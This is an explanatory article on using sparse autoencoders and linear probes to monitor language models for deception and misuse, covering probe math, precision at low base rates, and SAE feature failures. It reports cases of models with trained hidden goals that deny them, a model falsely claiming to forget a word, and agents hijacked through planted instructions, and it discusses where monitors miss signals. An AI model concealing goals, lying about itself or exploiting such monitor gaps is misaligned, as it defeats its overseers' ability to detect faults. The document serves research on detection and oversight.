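# Sparse autoencoders as a safety monitoring tool for language models

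## What a safety monitor can observe in a language model

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active "features", many of which match a concept a person can name. Researchers built the method to find out how language models work. They have since tried it as a safety monitor, a system that detects deception, cheating, harmful requests and other problems, either before a developer releases a model or while people use it. Many safety monitors are language models that check what another model writes. A sparse autoencoder analyzes the numbers a model computes while producing its text, so its value as a monitor depends on whether it can detect problems that the text doesn't show, or detect them with less computation.

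### From prompt to answer

Suppose a user types "How can I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a computer program. Software splits the text into about eight tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers set during training. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 of them. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

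vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own. The vector at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again.

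A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The prompt above and "How can I kill a person?" share their first five words, so the model computes identical activations for "kill" in both. The activations can differ only at later tokens, so a monitor that reads them only at "kill" cannot distinguish the programming question from the question about murder. For this reason, monitors usually read activations at the end of a prompt, or pool them across several tokens by taking the average or maximum.

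Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. They generate it token by token, like the rest of their output, and can draw on it when they write the answer.

### Who can see what

A monitor can therefore look at a model's outputs, its written reasoning or its activations.

Outputs are the answers and, where the model works as an agent, the commands it sends to other software. Anyone who uses the model sees their own share of these, and the company running it can see them all. But a model can have a fault that its answers do not give away. The Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, describe a model that they trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question, and to deny having any such goal unless the questioner gives a password. Interrogation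 gets nowhere with it. (Somebody who read enough of its physics answers might notice the habit. A secret goal that has not yet affected any answer would leave nothing to notice.)

A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. The company that runs the model can normally read this reasoning, while outside users may get a summary or nothing. The reasoning fails as evidence when the model leaves out the step that matters. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a lie detection study also from FAR.AI, calls reliance on written reasoning fragile, partly because developers have several times accidentally applied training pressure to their own models' reasoning.

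Activations exist only on the machines that run the model. Its developer can record them, and so can anyone who downloads a model with open weights, but an outside auditor with an ordinary account usually cannot. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note this limit in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Even with full access, a monitor can miss a fault because the activations contain the information in a form that its method cannot extract, or because the method detects something that merely resembled the fault in training.

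Monitoring activations takes less computation than monitoring text with a second language model, which has to process the whole exchange again. The first model has already computed the activations. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran an activation monitor on every token of a large model. It reduced output speed by 0.6% and used one extra graphics processor. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, reported that simple activation monitors and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors, which is a good reason to run both.

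### Reading activations with a linear probe

Nobody can tell what 4,096 decimals mean by looking at them, and a shorter list would have the same problem. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would change the individual entries but leave the model's behavior exactly the same. There is therefore no particular reason for entry 17 to stand for anything. If a concept is there to find, it may well lie in a direction, which is a weighted combination of many entries.

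To find one such direction, a developer can train a linear probe. The developer collects examples with and without some property, records the activations at one layer, and fits one weight per activation entry plus an offset so that the score is high for one group and low for the other. The score is w · x + b, where x is the activation, w the weights and b the offset. For example, a toy activation of (2, −1, 0.5) with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and offset −0.5 gives a score of 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 65%. Changes to the activation that are perpendicular to w do not affect the score.

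The training examples determine what w detects, which may differ from what its maker intended. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe questions use the same alarming words (the two "kill" prompts above come from it). This design should keep a probe from learning to detect only keywords. On prompts from other sources, the probes still flagged between 29% and 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful, so they had partly learned to detect the appearance of harm.

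A probe also needs someone to name the fault in advance and find examples of it. The main reason to consider a sparse autoencoder is that it learns its features without labels.

### How to score a monitor

Recall is the share of bad cases that set off an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Precision is the share of alarms set off by bad cases. A probe produces a score, so its operator must choose a threshold for the alarm, and lowering it raises both recall and the false positive rate. Researchers compare monitors without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.0. Many papers call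 it the AUC, and some report it as a percentage.

Recall and false positive rate can make a monitor look far more useful than it is to the people who answer its alarms. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are bad, a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 95 exchanges and wrongly flag about 10,000.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad exchanges | 95 | 5 | 100 |
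| Harmless exchanges | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All exchanges | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are correct, a precision of 0.94%. Precision is this low even though the monitor is reasonably good, with an AUROC of 0.97 if its ROC curve ran in straight lines through this single operating point. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless exchanges.

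The general formula needs only the share of bad cases (π), the recall (R) and the false positive rate (F):

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When bad cases become rarer, precision falls, but recall and the false positive rate stay the same because each is calculated from only one class of case. The AUROC also stays the same. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made this point for biologists in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, and it also applies to AI monitoring. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over by planting instructions in, for example, an email the agent reads. These detectors use records of the agent's actions instead of activations, but precision is calculated in the same way. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks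 in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. From those figures, the formula gives a precision of about 0.80 for the same detector on a test set that was half attacks. Test sets with such high proportions of attacks are common. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples.

The harm from low precision depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm cuts off the user, the monitor in the table wrongly cuts off 9,999 people to stop 95. If it sends the exchange to a slower, more thorough monitor, that second monitor has to check only about 1% of the traffic, and only five bad cases never reach it. Developers often combine a probe that uses little compute with a language model in this way.

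### Content and conduct

A safety monitor might be used to check whether a text requests help with a cyberattack or whether a model is lying. A careful enough reader could answer the first question from the text alone, but the second depends on what the model is doing or representing, which the text may not reveal.

The activation monitor that Alfano and colleagues built checks content for users trying to use a model for cybercrime and for replies that help them. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a collection of difficult benign sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large language model. But a language model had produced all the labels by going through the transcripts passage by passage and answering repeated questions about policy, so the evidence was already in the text. Training on more than a million labelled passages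 enabled the activation monitor to find that evidence quickly, at every token. The result can be explained without assuming that it detected anything the text concealed.

A probe that recognises harmful requests does not necessarily detect unsafe responses. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests scores the exchange 0.998, while a probe trained to predict an unsafe response scores it 0.069. Both are correct, because the request was harmful and the response was safe. The choice of target also changed how probes compared with text monitors. In one set of tests, probes were better than a pool of safety classifiers at recognising harmful requests, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.90, but performed about the same at judging whether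 the response was unsafe, with 0.83 against 0.84.

A probe can still predict a model's conduct. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues trained new probes directly on whether responses were safe, as judged by other models, using only the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests alone, where recognising that a request is harmful does not help. On three other models, it was between 0.889 and 0.938.

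Hollinsworth and colleagues give the clearest example of separating a model's conduct from the content of its text. They took two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. One has the goal and is lying, while the other does not and is honest. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure and the same denial, so a monitor that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. A probe on the activations, which the transcripts do not show, distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%, and with 94% recall at a 3% false positive rate. The probe was a small transformer that takes in several layers and many tokens, rather than a linear probe. At that false positive rate, if one denial in a thousand were a lie, about 3% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

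Monitoring for conduct, such as deception, is harder to test than monitoring for content, because labeling the examples requires knowing what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so by reflex, without intending to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, so its false statement is sincere.

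Hollinsworth and colleagues respond by setting intent aside and looking for statements that the model believes to be false. They infer its beliefs from a fact stated earlier in the conversation, the answer it gives once the pressure to lie is gone, or something its training must have taught it. Smith and colleagues had already considered this approach and the related one of deliberately training a fault into a model. They expect both to help but to run into much the same difficulty, since a researcher who has trained a model to behave deceptively still has to establish what it believes and why it acts as it does.

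## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into a monitor

A linear probe learns one direction from labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands or millions of directions at once from unlabelled text. The reason to expect those directions to match concepts is a hypothesis about how a model can store more concepts than it has dimensions.

### Superposition

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They started from two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

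Suppose a model has to represent three concepts in two dimensions. It could give them directions 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present with strength 2, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero leaves the right concept at the right strength. When two concepts are present with strength 2, the dot products are 1, 1 and −2, so the same step leaves the right two concepts but at half their strength. When all three are present with strength 2, they cancel and the activation is zero.

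Storing concepts as overlapping directions works only if few concepts occur together. Real models have a lot of room for these directions, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. Each concept therefore disturbs the others only slightly, but the disturbances add up when many are present. If models do store concepts this way, reading an activation requires recovering the list of directions, and an SAE is one way to do that.

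Much of the early evidence for superposition came from neurons, the hidden units inside a model's MLPs. Many seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, and the research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the model has enough dimensions for its concepts, but the concepts' directions do not line up with its neurons. With two neurons, for example, one concept might lie along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

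In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence, and that most neurons that look polysemantic started by detecting one thing and came to detect related things. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to find one of the original examples of a polysemantic neuron. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles", Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function.

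Other work from 2026 supports this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" for both. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

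The case for neurons weakens somewhat with scale. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) say that neurons are sparse and can be described concisely. When they kept about 8% of the neurons in selected parts of one model, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold, so an auditor would have a much longer list to read.

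For monitoring, this dispute is mostly about whether a developer needs to train an SAE. Every MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so the model already has a set of directions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons picked without labelled examples mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at finding harmful text, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. An SAE can work even if the superposition hypothesis is wrong, as long as a few directions at a time approximate each activation well. Its reconstruction error measures how close the approximation is.

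### Encoder, decoder and training loss

Write h for an activation with d entries. An SAE has two layers, an encoder that computes m features and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from them, and m is usually much larger than d:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is one feature's encoder direction. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with h, adds that feature's offset from b_enc, and applies the activation rule σ, which sets most of the results to zero. This gives the feature activations f. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by its decoder direction, a column of W_dec, then adds up the results and the offset b_dec to get ĥ, the reconstruction of h.

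Training adjusts all these weights to reduce a loss with two parts. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, it is the average over many tokens of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

where d_i is the decoder direction of feature i. The first part is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty whose strength λ the developer chooses. Without a penalty, the SAE could reach perfect reconstruction and be useless. For example, 8,192 features are enough to copy a 4,096-entry activation exactly, with one feature for the positive values of each entry and one for the negative values. About 4,096 features would then be active on every token, and they would be no easier to interpret than the original numbers. The factor ‖d_i‖ closes a loophole: otherwise training could shrink every feature activation and lengthen its decoder direction to match, which would lower the penalty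 without making anything sparser.

Templeton and colleagues used the simplest activation rule, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Their penalty grows with the size of each activation, so it shrinks strong, useful activations as well as weak ones. Two newer rules, TopK and JumpReLU, avoid this shrinkage. TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the developer directly sets the number of active features. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold θ, leaves values above θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training with JumpReLU commonly penalises the number of active features instead of their size.

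The choice between TopK and JumpReLU affects how many features a monitor must compute. A monitor that needs ten features can compute just those ten under JumpReLU, but under TopK it must compute every feature, because whether one is active depends on how it ranks against the others. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE at OpenAI with TopK, keeping 64 features per token. For monitoring, they replaced TopK with JumpReLU and set one shared threshold so that an average of 64 features stayed active.

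### A worked example

In a small example, the activation is h = (3, 1) and the SAE has three features. Their encoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the decoder uses the same directions. All offsets are zero, and every feature has a JumpReLU threshold of 1.5.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Dot product with h | 3 | 1 | −3 |
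| Activation after the threshold | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The features are (3, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0). The error is (0, 1), which has a squared length of 1. The squared length of h is 9 + 1 = 10, so the SAE has lost a tenth of h's squared length.

The lost tenth might be the part that matters, even though the reconstruction looks good. Suppose the second entry carries a weak sign of deception. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) and offset −0.5 scores h at 0.5, which is above zero and raises an alarm, but it scores the rebuilt vector at −0.5. No classifier on the features could tell h = (3, 1) from h = (3, 0), because both produce the same features. Lowering feature B's threshold to 0.5 would recover the signal, but it would also let through more weak and possibly meaningless activations on other tokens. TopK with k = 1 would also discard the second entry here, and would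 still discard it at 2.9, which the JumpReLU threshold lets through.

The losses in a real SAE can be larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of features in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that none of 10 million sampled tokens activated them. This left the largest with roughly 12 million live features.

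### Which concepts get a feature

An SAE has a fixed number of features, so it cannot represent every concept, and training favours concepts that reduce the loss often. Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large an SAE must be to have a feature for it. Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) develop this into a theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's representations consist of fixed "atoms", and derive that larger SAEs recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common in the training data.

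The theory predicts that larger SAEs keep many of the features found by smaller ones, and that SAEs trained on different data share the features common to both datasets. It also predicts that a large enough SAE recovers both a broad concept and its narrower subtypes. These predictions held in SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. This is encouraging because many researchers had thought that features were unstable and tended to split as an SAE grew. But the tests used two embedding models, which turn text into vectors for purposes such as search, and it is unclear how much carries over to models that write text or act as agents.

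The ordering by frequency is a drawback for a safety monitor because many of the states a developer most wants to detect, such as an intention to sabotage a task, are probably rare in ordinary text. A developer can train a larger SAE or add data in which the rare state is more common. Adding such data requires some idea of what to look for, which removes part of the reason for using an SAE.

### How features get their labels

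After training, each feature is identified only by a number. To label a feature, researchers run the SAE over a large collection of text, look at the passages where the feature is most active, and write a description that fits them. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest Sonnet SAE, for instance, turned out to be about the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model can write the descriptions, which is the only practical way to label millions of features.

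A language model can also check the description. Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations for each of a few features and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text matched the proposed label. The scale ran from 0, for a feature completely irrelevant to the text, to 3, for one that cleanly identified it. Strong activations matched their labels well, and weaker ones matched less closely. The bridge feature, for example, also responds weakly to other bridges and monuments. A feature for transit infrastructure responds strongly to trains, ferries and wormholes, and weakly to mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. An alarm's threshold should therefore fall within the range of activations where somebody has checked the label.

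These ratings measure whether the concept is present in passages where the feature is active, which is close to measuring precision. A monitor also needs recall, meaning that the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found recall harder to measure rigorously. They also warn against reading too much into the existence of features for deception or power-seeking, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. For example, a novel with a dishonest narrator could well activate a deception feature. Researchers can also test a label by artificially raising the feature's activation and checking whether the model's output changes as expected from the label. The next section covers tests of how often labels fail.

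### From token features to an alarm

Suppose an operator wants an alarm for harassment. The SAE supplies a list of feature activations for each token, and the operator has to turn these lists into a single decision about the conversation.

The operator begins by choosing features. Without labelled examples, the operator searches the feature descriptions for relevant ones. With labelled examples, Tillman and Mossing average each feature's activation over the positive passages and over the negative ones, then keep the features whose averages differ most. About 1,000 features, from a dictionary of roughly half a million, worked best across their tasks. For harassment, ten features were enough to be competitive when the training set was largest.

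Choosing the most active features works less well than choosing features whose average activity differs between topics. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, a study of topic monitoring, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) kept 150 features from each of ten layers in two Gemma 3 models. On the larger model, with one of their classifiers, features chosen for total activity gave an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 87.4%, compared with 96.4% for features chosen by the difference between topics. Features that are active all the time may carry little information about the topic.

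Pooling then reduces each feature's values across many tokens to one value. If a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 3 and 0, the maximum is 3 and the mean is 0.75. In a 400-token reply with the same single activation, the maximum would still be 3 but the mean would be 0.0075. The maximum suits a problem that shows up in one phrase, and the mean suits a state that lasts through a whole reply.

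Taking the maximum over all tokens causes more false alarms as texts get longer. If a feature is wrongly active on one token in 10,000, it will be active somewhere in about 10% of harmless 1,000-token texts. For some properties, most of the signal is at the end of the text. When Tillman and Mossing classified film reviews as positive or negative, taking the maximum did worse than using the last token when training data was scarce. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe turn-averaged SAEs, which work on a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token.

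Max-pooling, which takes the highest value of each feature across a conversation, makes sense for SAEs because each feature is supposed to represent something. The individual entries of a raw activation aren't, so their highest values mean little. Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling improved SAE probes and made probes on raw activations worse. A fairer comparison would use a linear probe to score the raw activation at every token and take the highest score, because the probe measures activations along a meaningful direction.

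The pooled values go to a classifier, usually logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight. For example, if the classifier uses one feature with a weight of 2 and an offset of −4, a maximum activation of 3 gives a score of 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. An operator relying on a single feature can skip the classifier and compare the maximum with a threshold. Either way, the threshold should come from a large sample of harmless traffic that resembles actual use.

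A monitor can do all this while the model is still writing, provided it uses only the tokens so far. A running maximum is easy to update, and in the four-token example it could set off the alarm at the third token. Mallagundla and Patel trained small networks to assign one of seven business topics to every token in finished conversations written by another model. They then ran the same networks on text as Gemma generated it. This works because a model computes a token's activation in the same way whether it reads the token or writes it.

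Their results also show that classifiers can mislabel text that fits none of their categories. The classifiers had no "none of these" option, so when the researchers inserted jokes and small talk, the classifiers mostly labeled them as general news. One type of classifier assigned about as much confidence to those labels as to its correct ones. A safety classifier trained on a fixed list of harms could fail in the same way on a harm that isn't on the list.

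### Costs

Most of the computation goes into training the SAE, and it grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE on 136 billion tokens of ordinary training text and a further 7.7 billion tokens of chat to adapt it from the base version of GPT-4o to the chat version. None of that text needed labels. But an SAE is specific to one layer of one model, so a developer who releases a new model has to train another SAE or check that the old one still works.

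Some developers can avoid this expense by using published SAEs. Google DeepMind has published SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two open SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters.

Running a trained SAE takes much less computation than training one. For a model with activations of 4,096 entries, an encoder with 131,072 features performs about 537 million multiplications per token. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion, so the full encoder at one layer would add about 7% to the model's computation. A monitor that needs only 1,000 of the features can leave out the decoder and perform 4.1 million multiplications, or about 0.05% of the model's own. A linear probe performs 4,096. Keeping only the needed features also saves memory. Mallagundla and Patel needed 3.84 million encoder parameters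 for their chosen features on the larger Gemma model, compared with 839 million for the ten complete SAEs.

Their classifiers were also smaller than ones trained on raw activations, with 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters against 7.6 to 20.7 million on the larger model. This was the main benefit they found, since the SAE was not necessary for accuracy. They attribute the difference to input size, which was 1,500 features with the SAE and 25,600 entries with raw activations. A standard compression method could also shrink the raw input, but the comparison did not include one, so the reduction may have little to do with SAEs.

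Training a classifier on top of an SAE still requires labelled examples, which are a separate expense. Tillman and Mossing used 2,610 moderation passages labelled by experts. Mallagundla and Patel had a language model write and label 10,000 conversations. Synthetic examples cost less, but a classifier trained on them may learn patterns specific to the model that wrote them.

### Five uses

A live alarm is the most obvious use of SAEs, and the one where linear probes compete with them most strongly. It normally requires labelled examples to train a classifier. An operator who trusts one feature's description could set an alarm on that feature without labelled examples, but would still need them to estimate how many real problems the alarm missed.

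An operator can also search past transcripts. If the system saves each token's active features, the operator can later find every conversation in which a particular feature was strongly active, even if nobody cared about that feature at the time. Storage is manageable because few features are active on each token. With 64 active features, at four bytes for each feature's number and two for its value, a token takes 384 bytes, compared with 8,192 bytes for a raw activation of 4,096 two-byte entries. The search itself needs no labelled examples. A linear probe could also search saved raw activations, but someone would have to train a new probe for each question.

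To compare two versions of a model, a developer runs the same texts through both, applies the same SAE to both sets of activations, and ranks the features by how much their activity has changed. If a feature labelled as flattery was active on 2% of reply tokens before a round of training and on 9% afterwards, the training may have made the model more sycophantic. No one has to label the texts as good or bad. If the SAE was trained on the old version, the method can miss a state that exists only in the new one. A rise in reconstruction error would suggest that this had happened, but wouldn't identify the new state.

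Open-ended discovery depends more than any other use on having features for many concepts at once. If an agent deletes a log file, an auditor could list the features that were more active at that moment than during ordinary file work and read their descriptions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Listing features requires no labelled examples, so the auditor can do it before knowing what the problem is. But with up to 300 active features on each token, a 1,000-token transcript can contain 300,000 feature activations, and a person or another model has to decide which of them are interesting. The result is a hypothesis that the auditor has to test in some other way.

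The last use is to explain an alarm from another monitor. Suppose a linear probe with weights w has flagged an activation. Because the decoder is linear, the probe's score splits exactly into parts:

w · h + b = Σ f_i (w · d_i) + w · (h − ĥ) + w · b_dec + b

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the score, the term after the sum comes from the reconstruction error, and the rest is constant. In the worked example, a probe with weights (0.5, 1) and no offset gives h = (3, 1) a score of 2.5. Feature A contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the remaining 1 comes from the error, so the SAE explains 60% of the score. If feature A's label described something harmless, the operator would have a reason to suspect the probe, though 40% of the score would be unexplained. Breaking down the score this way needs no labelled examples beyond those used to train the probe.

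### Can features reveal more than the activations do?

The encoder computes the features f only from the activation h, so the features cannot contain more information about a property than the activation does. This is the data-processing inequality, I(Y; f) ≤ I(Y; h), where Y is the property and I measures how much information one quantity contains about another. An ideal classifier with unlimited examples would do at least as well with raw activations as with features, and often better, because the thresholds discard weak signals.

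An SAE can help in two ways, because real classifiers have limited examples and limited flexibility. The first is to make a property easier to learn. With 20 labelled examples and 4,096 weights, infinitely many directions perfectly separate the positive examples from the negative ones, and most of them will fail on new cases. Training the SAE on billions of unlabelled tokens has already identified directions that are likely to be meaningful, so if a single feature matches the property, the developer only has to pick it out.

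In a large dictionary, some features may match the labels by chance. Suppose there are ten labelled texts, five positive and five negative, and 16,384 features with no connection to the property. If each feature is active in half of all texts, about 16 of them will match the labels perfectly by chance. If each is active in one text in 20, the expected number falls to about 0.004. Sparsity therefore helps when there are few examples, though max-pooling over long texts reduces this benefit because each feature has more chances to be active somewhere. If the SAE has no feature for the property, or spreads it thinly over hundreds, the developer would do better with the raw activations.

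The other way is through the nonlinear activation rule. Suppose that in the worked example h = (3, 0) and h = (−3, 0) are both dangerous while h = (0, 0) is harmless. No linear probe on h can separate the dangerous points from the harmless one. The harmless point lies halfway between the dangerous ones, so its score is the average of theirs, and if both of theirs are above the threshold, its score is too. The SAE turns the three activations into (3, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 0). A linear classifier that adds features A and C and subtracts 1.5 gives 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, which is correct. A small neural network trained on h could learn the same rule, so this is an advantage over linear probes in particular, and only when they can't separate the dangerous activations from the harmless ones.

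Tillman and Mossing have some evidence on which of these effects matters in practice. They trained probes on the SAE's values before the activation rule had set any to zero. At a single token, those values are a linear function of h, so a linear classifier on them is also a linear probe on h. After max-pooling, these probes did about as well as probes on the finished features, so the thresholds added little. The improvement in their experiments seems to have come from taking the maximum across tokens along the SAE's directions. A monitor that reads only the last token of a prompt would not get that benefit.

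## Whether a feature means what its label says

An operator who sets an alarm on a feature labelled "deception" relies on the label being right. The label can fit the passages where the feature is most active but poorly predict where else it is active.

### The safety features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known features of this kind come from the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They found features for security flaws in code, sycophantic praise, secrecy and "biding time". Some were abstract. A feature for backdoors in software was also active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a USB drive inside, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

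The passages that most activate these features are mostly about people and companies, though. The sycophancy feature activates most strongly on lines such as a toast to the emperor Nero, and a feature for treacherous turns does so on complaints about internet platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate their market. These passages don't show whether the same features become active when Claude itself flatters or betrays someone, which Templeton and colleagues considered a more interesting question than whether the features exist. The features' existence did not surprise them, since the model was trained on many stories about betrayal and killer robots. They also wrote that their work did not show any feature to be useful for safety.

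When researchers asked Sonnet questions about itself, features for destructive AI, consciousness and ghosts became active. There may be an ordinary explanation, since a model might use a feature for harmful AI while explaining that its training makes it harmless. An alarm on that feature could therefore give a false alarm whenever a user asked the chatbot what it was.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes an experiment in which Claude 3 Sonnet was asked to forget a word. It falsely replied that it had, though a transformer cannot erase a word from the text it is processing. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Raising that feature to twice its maximum observed value made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. The feature was clearly relevant to the lie, but an operator searching the feature descriptions for "lying" would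 not have found it.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often divides a concept among several features. San Francisco had one feature in the smallest Sonnet SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. An operator who set an alarm on one of the eleven would cover only part of the concept.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured feature splitting with spelling, where the right answer is known for every word. In one SAE for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They don't consider splitting much of a problem, because both features are easy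 to find.

Absorption is worse, because the original feature remains and looks intact. In another of the Gemma SAEs, a feature for words starting with "s" had an F1 score of 0.81 and was active on most such words, but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature was on other words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, the model became much less able to name the first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed the part of it that pointed towards "starts with S".

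This arrangement lowers the training loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" contains both. With one feature for each, the sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 (leaving out the factor λ). The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single feature pointing along it reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41. Merging the two never causes an error, because "short" always begins with "s". The SAE can therefore reduce the penalty by leaving the general "starts with S" feature inactive on "short".

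Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial concepts that fit an SAE's assumptions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only alongside another, the feature for the broader concept was inactive whenever the narrower concept was present. More training would not help, because this behavior lowers the training loss.

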